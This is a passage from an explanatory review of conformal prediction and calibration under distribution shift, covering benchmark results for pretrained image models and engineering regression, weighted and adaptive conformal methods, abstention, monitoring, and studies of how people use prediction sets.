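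The remaining two methods added selective prediction to the deep ensemble. The ensemble with the density score had the smallest average coverage error of the five selective methods, but it also made predictions least often. On aerial images, its coverage rose from 81.2% to 84.7%, but it left out almost a third of the images.

### Has stronger pretraining helped?

The networks in these studies were each trained mostly on one dataset. Newer vision models are first trained on far larger collections, which seems to make coverage more robust on ordinary photographs. It hasn't solved the problem for severe changes in the data or for specialised images.

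Fillioux and colleagues set conformal thresholds for three pretrained models on ImageNet and then tested them on four variants of it. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an older network, ResNet-50, had misclassified. The table gives coverage at the 90% level for two conformal scores, LAC and adaptive prediction sets (APS), with the number of labels per set in brackets:

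| Test images | DINOv2, LAC | DINOv2, APS | VICReg, LAC | VICReg, APS | CLIP, LAC | CLIP, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90% (1.4) | 90% (7.5) | 90% (3.1) | 90% (13.5) | 90% (3.0) | 90% (9.5) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 88% (1.4) | 89% (9.5) | 87% (3.2) | 87% (12.5) | 88% (2.9) | 86% (6.8) |
| Sketch | 88% (1.4) | 90% (10.9) | 83% (3.5) | 88% (22.0) | 88% (3.2) | 90% (13.0) |
| ImageNet-R | 87% (1.3) | 91% (7.5) | 76% (5.8) | 90% (27.4) | 89% (3.4) | 93% (11.9) |
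| ImageNet-A | 65% (1.6) | 90% (25.3) | 53% (8.4) | 88% (59.8) | 65% (6.8) | 91% (39.4) |

With APS, coverage stayed close to 90% even on ImageNet-A, because the prediction sets grew. When a model spreads its probability over many labels, APS needs more labels to reach its threshold, while fewer labels pass LAC's threshold. APS still left some classes with no coverage on ImageNet-A. VICReg did worst there, perhaps because it is a wider version of ResNet-50 and shares some of its weaknesses.

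These figures may be too favourable. Fillioux and colleagues don't make clear whether they also trained the models' final layers on the variants, which would have made the change much milder. Other results are less encouraging. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, and its proposed method reached the target coverage only with very large prediction sets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that split conformal prediction lost coverage whether the ImageNet photographs had added noise, blur or fog.

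Other recent studies measure calibration error instead of coverage. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three heavily pretrained models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older designs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than one of the older models (86.2% compared with 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), at 9.4 points compared with 3.8. As image corruption grew stronger, ECE rose for the older models and fell for the newer ones.

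The newer models had not become better at recognising corrupted images. Corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence, which pushes a model towards overconfidence and partly cancels the error in a model that starts out underconfident. Coverage should behave the same way, because an underconfident model returns larger prediction sets than it needs and so has some margin when accuracy drops. Calibrating the model on ordinary images removes that margin. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary photographs from 9.4 to 1.6 points, but it raised EVA's ECE by 3.4 points at the strongest level of corruption.

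Hekler and colleagues also found that results from web photographs did not hold for four medical image collections, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the design was old or new.

Pretraining on the same kind of image as the test data doesn't necessarily help either. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures, training only a small final layer on each. Most of the encoders were pretrained, some on satellite or aerial images and others on everyday photographs. The two groups were equally well calibrated on clear pictures. Under simulated clouds and other disturbances, every encoder got worse, and those pretrained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than the others. On two datasets of colour images, their ECE rose from about 2 to 44 points under heavy cloud,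 compared with 25 points for the encoders pretrained on everyday photographs.

Ensembles, the most robust method in the 2019 and 2021 studies, could not make up for this. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also cites evidence that ensembles are not always better calibrated than their members.

Declining to answer when confidence was low also failed. Under the heaviest cloud, almost every picture passed the confidence threshold, although accuracy averaged only 15%. Lehmann and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the encoders' internal representations. In encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, clouds changed the representation less than in the other encoders but destroyed just as much of the information needed for the task. An outlier score based on that representation would probably miss many of the cloudy pictures too, because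 their representations would still resemble those of clear pictures.

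## What can be done when deployment data may differ?

Engineers often know how working conditions will differ from the training data. A builder may have strength tests on month-old concrete but need to know its strength after a year. A power company may want to forecast a plant's output in a heatwave hotter than any on record. In October 2026, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis used cases like these to compare 12 methods at the 95% level in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*.

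### From a random split to a new regime

Lawal and colleagues tested each method on seven datasets in three ways. The first test used a random split. In the second, called soft shift, the test cases leaned towards one end of a variable, such as the age of the concrete, but still overlapped with the training cases. In the third, called hard shift, the test cases came from a range or regime with little or no training data:

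| Dataset | Outcome | Training cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Up to 28 days old | Older |
| Energy | Heating load of buildings | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds |
| Naval | Wear of a ship's gas turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24–27 knots |
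| Jet engines | Remaining life | One type of fault | A second type as well |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide level | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 |

The first five are extrapolations. In the last two, the features mostly stay within a familiar range, but their relation to the outcome changes. The table gives averages over the seven datasets, with widths as a share of the outcome's full range:

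| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, soft shift | Worst group, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| NGBoost (trees predicting a Gaussian) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
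| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Quantile LightGBM | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted CQR, answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 0.36 |

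With a random split, all four conformal methods had at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always return a finite interval each averaged between 40% and 75% coverage. Together they averaged 46% on the five extrapolations and 81% on the other two datasets, so the kind of change mattered more than the method.

A statistical test on the interval scores found no consistent ranking of the methods under hard shift, and no method had the best score on more than two datasets. With only seven datasets, the test could easily miss a real difference. Even so, a user can't pick a safe method from this table. The conformal Gaussian process had the highest average coverage of the 11 methods, but its coverage was 100% on concrete and 32% on yachts.

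Coverage fell most where predictions became much less accurate. The typical error grew 1.4-fold on the power plant data and 70-fold on the yacht data. Across methods and datasets, this growth had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the loss of coverage. Even the three methods with the smallest errors under hard shift had coverage of only 40% to 55%, because their intervals hardly widened as their errors grew.

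### Three ways to fail

Methods based on decision trees failed because their intervals stayed the same beyond the training range. A tree sorts the training cases into groups and gives the same prediction to every case in a group. Any case beyond the training range falls into an outermost group, however far away it is. In one run on the energy data, two tree-based methods predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre for buildings with 40% glazing, the same as for 25%. The true average was 25.4. All the tree-based methods had coverage of 2% to 4% on this dataset and zero on the yacht data. A conformal step doesn't help, because it sets the size of its correction using cases from the range where the predictions were good.

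Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the data, but the kernel determines by how much. With a standard smooth kernel, the Gaussian process covered every naval test case with intervals twice as wide as the range of outcomes. With a rougher kernel, selected by tuning, coverage fell to 80% and the width to 1.39 times the range. On the energy data, however, tuning raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

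Deep ensembles tended to give wider intervals where their errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but the intervals contained the truth only 60% of the time because the networks' predictions differed too little. Multiplying all the widths by a constant might fix the coverage, but the right constant depends on the errors in the new conditions. Split conformal prediction gave every interval the same width, so rescaling its intervals could not separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

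Tuning on the training data could not prevent these failures. For each method, Lawal and colleagues tried between 3 and 12 settings and usually kept the one with the best interval score on held-out training cases. The rank correlation between improvement on those cases and improvement on test cases was 0.33 for random test cases and 0.40 under soft shift, but only 0.04 under hard shift, where the tuned model beat the default settings 49% of the time. Two kernels may fit a ship's behaviour equally well up to 21 knots but give very different intervals at 27 knots, and validation cases from the slower range cannot show which is right.

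### Weighted conformal prediction

For milder changes there is a remedy with a proof. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new data. Their method uses the weight

w(x) = (density of x in the new data) / (density of x in the old data)

Suppose that 10% of the flats in a bank's calibration data are large, but 50% of those in its new portfolio are. A large flat then has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and an ordinary one has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The split version of the method works as follows:

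1. Compute a score for each of the n calibration cases, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.
2. Find the weight of each calibration case and of the new case, and divide each by the sum of all n + 1 weights, so that the resulting shares add up to 1.
3. Sort the calibration scores and add up their shares, starting from the smallest score, until the total reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is d.
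4. Build the interval from d as before. If the total never reaches 1 − α, return an infinite interval.

When all the weights are equal, each share is 1/(n + 1) and d is the same as before. The proof extends the earlier argument about ranks. Suppose we know the n + 1 cases but not which one is new. Each is equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability, but under covariate shift its probability is proportional to its weight w(x). The new score therefore behaves like a draw from the n + 1 scores with those probabilities.

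The new case's share of the total weight counts as an infinite score because its outcome is unknown. At the 95% level, the interval is finite only if this share is at most 5%, so the calibration weights must add up to at least 19 times the new case's weight. With 200 calibration sales, 20 of them large, the weights add up to 200. A new large flat has a weight of 5, so its share is 5/205, or 2.4%, and its interval is finite. With 40 sales, 4 of them large, its share is 5/45, or 11%, and its interval is infinite, though an ordinary flat would still get a finite one.

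In practice, the user has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to tell new cases from old ones using only their features. If the classifier assigns a case a probability p of being new, the case's weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels out. This method requires a sample of new cases, but not their outcomes.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, drawing test cases so that the mix of features changed in a known way. Across 5,000 trials at the 90% level, ordinary split conformal prediction had 82.2% coverage on the changed data. The weighted version had 90.8% coverage with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights.

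Coverage also varied more between trials, because weighting reduces the amount of useful calibration data. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 200 sales above, this is about 72. The formula for the luck of the calibration set then gives a standard deviation of true coverage at the 95% level of about 2.5 percentage points, up from about 1.5.

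The guarantee holds only if the distribution of outcomes for given features stays the same and the weights are known or well estimated, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) also points out. If all prices have risen by 10%, no reweighting of old sales will correct the intervals.

### When the method declines to answer

Lawal and colleagues applied the same weighting to conformalised quantile regression. The table shows the effective sample size, the share of cases with an infinite interval (abstention), and coverage among the rest:

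| Dataset | Effective size, soft shift | Abstention | Coverage | Effective size, hard shift | Abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | – |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | – |
| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
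| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Under soft shift, the method worked well where it had enough data. On six of the datasets, its average coverage was 95%, up from 91% for the unweighted version, and its coverage in the worst group was 92%, up from 83%. Some of that gain may come from leaving out difficult cases, since coverage is calculated only on the cases the method answers.

Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolations. Abstaining is sensible when the calibration data contain no similar cases, but the intervals it did give were not always reliable. On the concrete data, it answered only about eight cases per run, and a third of those intervals missed the true value. On the jet engine and air quality data, coverage of the answered cases was close to nominal, but this was not guaranteed because the relation between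 features and outcome had changed.

The method abstains because it has too few relevant calibration cases, and better estimates of the weights would not have reduced abstention. Lawal and colleagues knew the true weights for the soft shift on six datasets, and using them raised abstention slightly, from 26% of cases to 28%. On the small yacht dataset, the method abstained on 31% of cases even with a random split.

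Someone still has to handle the cases a model leaves unanswered. Lawal and colleagues suggest a safety margin, human review or a new measurement. In their essay on medicine, Kompa and colleagues want models to be able to answer "I don't know", so that doctors can seek more expertise or data. They describe a scheme that assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty to an abstention. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the model should abstain whenever its chance of error exceeds 20%. Whether a conformal interval is infinite, however, depends on the amount of relevant calibration data, not on the harm a mistake would do or the time a doctor would spend.

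### Using disagreement between equations

Old data alone cannot guarantee coverage in a new range, so one option is to add other knowledge, such as physical laws or a few new measurements. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (Cham, Tama and Wang, 2026) looks for equations that could explain the data. A language model proposes formulas, a program fits their constants, and the method keeps up to 24 of the best. Equations that agree within the training range may diverge beyond it, so the method widens the intervals where their predictions differ more. It sets the intervals' overall scale with a conformal step on held-out cases from the training range.

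On 109 test problems at the 90% level, constant-width conformal intervals had 63% coverage beyond the training range in the best version of the equation search. Intervals based on disagreement had 96% coverage with the same predictions. In a simpler version of the search, switching to disagreement-based intervals raised coverage from 67% to 91%. On problems where both kinds had adequate coverage, they were typically about equally wide.

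The test problems suit this approach because the true answer to each is an equation. The choice of candidate equations also matters. With another search method, which combines terms from a fixed library, using the candidates' disagreement raised coverage from 37% to only 76%. If all the candidates make the same mistake, their disagreement is as uninformative as an ensemble's.

### Calibrating on whole engines

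Some losses of coverage are avoidable because they come from how the user splits the data. The jet engine dataset, for example, contains many readings from each engine. If the user assigns readings to training and calibration at random, the model will have been trained on other readings from every calibration engine, so its calibration errors will be smaller than its errors on a new engine.

Lawal and colleagues compared this with setting aside whole engines for calibration. The test engines were new to the model in both cases, but there was no other change in the data:

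| Method | Coverage, whole engines | Coverage, single readings | Worst group, whole engines | Worst group, single readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| CQR | 95% | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 91% | 80% |
| Weighted CQR | 95% | 94% | 86% | 81% |

The groups are based on an engine's remaining life. Calibrating on single readings also made the intervals roughly 10% to 30% narrower, so the worse method looked more precise. The same reasoning applies to models that must work in new hospitals or with new sensors, although this experiment covers only engines. The drawback of calibrating by engine is that the number of independent calibration cases is closer to the number of engines than to the number of readings.

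### Adjusting the level as outcomes arrive

If outcomes become known during use, the model can learn from its misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α by a working value α_t. After each outcome, they update it:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. At a nominal 90% with the paper's setting of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises α_t by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

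This rule guarantees the long-run share of misses for any sequence of data. If α_t falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so α_t must rise again. The reverse happens above 1, where the set is empty. Since α_t can't drift away, the updates must nearly cancel out, and after T outcomes

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting value. With the settings above, the right-hand side is 181/T. The bound is therefore 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and one point after about 18,000. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the widths less stable. The guarantee also doesn't make the intervals useful, since a method could satisfy it by alternating between infinite and empty sets.

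The method adapted well to changes in real data. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and reported in detail on four for which fixed conformal intervals clearly failed. Adaptive coverage stayed near 90% for these four, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also predicted votes in about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 election, ordering the counties from east to west to imitate election night. The fixed method's coverage dropped sharply where the order crossed into a new time zone, while the adaptive method's stayed close to 90%.

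Adaptive coverage still depended on the choice of score, and it swung much further from 90% when Gibbs and Candès did not divide stock errors by the predicted volatility. Their theory for coverage at individual times, rather than the long-run average, also assumed that the size of the shift was known. A later method, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removes that assumption and adapts as the size of the shift changes.

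The original rule needs each outcome before the next prediction, but a bank may wait months for a sale price. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies outcomes that arrive τ steps late. Its update uses each outcome to set the level for the interval τ steps after the one that outcome tested. With a delay of five steps, the first outcome affects the sixth interval and the second affects the seventh. This splits the procedure into five separate sequences, each with a fifth of the data. Applying the bound above to each sequence makes the overall bound about τ times as large. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) also handles delays by running interleaved copies, and *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends its guarantee to outcomes that arrive up to a fixed number of rounds late.

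El Halabi and Brandt argue that the effect of the delay depends on how long past errors remain informative. A ten-step delay is long if errors are related for only a few steps, but short if they are related for hundreds. In their simulations, the ratio of the delay to this period explained performance well when each error depended directly on the previous one, but less well when the size of the errors varied over time or switched between hidden states.

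### Monitoring a model in use

The air quality data show that a model can pass its tests and still fail as soon as conditions change. On held-out hours from before December 2004, the four methods that Lawal and colleagues followed month by month had 93% to 97% coverage. From December to March, monthly coverage was 86% to 93% for CQR, 77% to 84% for the deep ensemble and 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process. Coverage dropped suddenly, so checks in November would not have predicted the drop.

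A modest number of outcomes can reveal a drop this large. Seven or more misses in 50 independent cases would occur only about 1% of the time if true coverage were 95%, but about 90% of the time if it had fallen to 80%. Hourly readings from one sensor are not independent, so an alarm based on them would need more than 50. Lawal and colleagues also recommend comparing new errors with those seen in validation, because larger errors usually came with lower coverage.

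Until outcomes arrive, a user can monitor only the features and the intervals. A simple check of the features' ranges would have missed the change in the air quality data, because at most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the training range on any one feature. The classifier used to compute the weights was more sensitive, and the effective sample size fell from 579 to 33. But on the jet engine data, the effective sample size was 344 with a random split and 367 with the new type of fault, so it gave no warning that one method's coverage had fallen to 53%. A small effective sample size is therefore a reason to collect outcomes early, but coverage can still fall when it is large.

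How well interval width signals a change in the data also depends on the method. Wider intervals from a deep ensemble could be a useful warning, but tree-based and split conformal intervals would hardly widen.

### Do people make good use of prediction sets?

Kompa and colleagues recommended coverage partly because clinicians can understand it, but understanding a coverage rate may not lead to better decisions. Two experiments from 2024 tested decision-making directly, and their results differed.

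Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with three tasks: recognising objects in photographs, judging the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Participants received no help, the model's top three labels, or a conformal set with about the same coverage as the top three. They also saw the coverage rate. In all three tasks, people with conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people with three labels, but they were not always faster than people without help.

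The conformal sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels, so they left fewer wrong options than a list of three. Participants could also judge from a set's size how uncertain the model was. The trial shows that people can benefit from these two properties together, but it does not show that participants understood the coverage rate.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people to label 16 ImageNet photographs each. Twelve of the 16 had severe blur, snow, frost or similar corruption. Participants received either no predictions, the top label with its probability, the top ten labels with their probabilities, or a 95% conformal set. On ordinary photographs, participants with conformal sets did no better than those with the top labels, and sometimes worse. On corrupted photographs, the sets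 had some advantage, especially when small. Participants were willing to pay about the same for each kind of help, or slightly less for the sets.

Much of the disagreement may come from what each study compared with prediction sets. Cresswell and colleagues showed people the top three labels without probabilities. Zhang and colleagues included the probabilities, which made their alternative more informative. They also used 1,000 possible labels instead of 10 or 20, and some of their prediction sets contained more than 100. The results favour prediction sets most when the sets are short and the model's probabilities are unreliable. Both experiments tested members of the public with lists of labels, so we can't infer from them how a doctor or a lender would use a numerical interval.

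People can also reject a prediction set and choose an answer outside it. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez suggesting that people are more accurate when they must choose from the set, provided the model is well calibrated. But under that rule, their accuracy cannot exceed the sets' coverage, so if a change in the data lowers coverage to 60%, even an expert can be right at most 60% of the time.

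Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, see a more basic difficulty in the unclear relation between a coverage guarantee and a decision maker's goals. A doctor given a set of possible diagnoses does not learn from it how likely each one is or which treatment to choose.

The same difficulty arises when a computer makes the decision. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, 2026) gives the example of a storm barrier that costs 10% of the damage it would prevent. Deploying it is worthwhile if the chance of a storm is above 10%. If a model forecasts 15% when the true chance is 5%, the user deploys the barrier and spends twice the average loss it prevents. Prediction sets can make decisions less sensitive to such errors, but ordinary adaptive methods choose the sets without considering the costs.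 Wang and colleagues adjust these methods to reduce the expected loss while keeping the same long-run coverage. On four series of real decisions, including whether to cut electricity use before a possible price spike, their method had lower average losses than the alternatives, including two versions of adaptive conformal inference.
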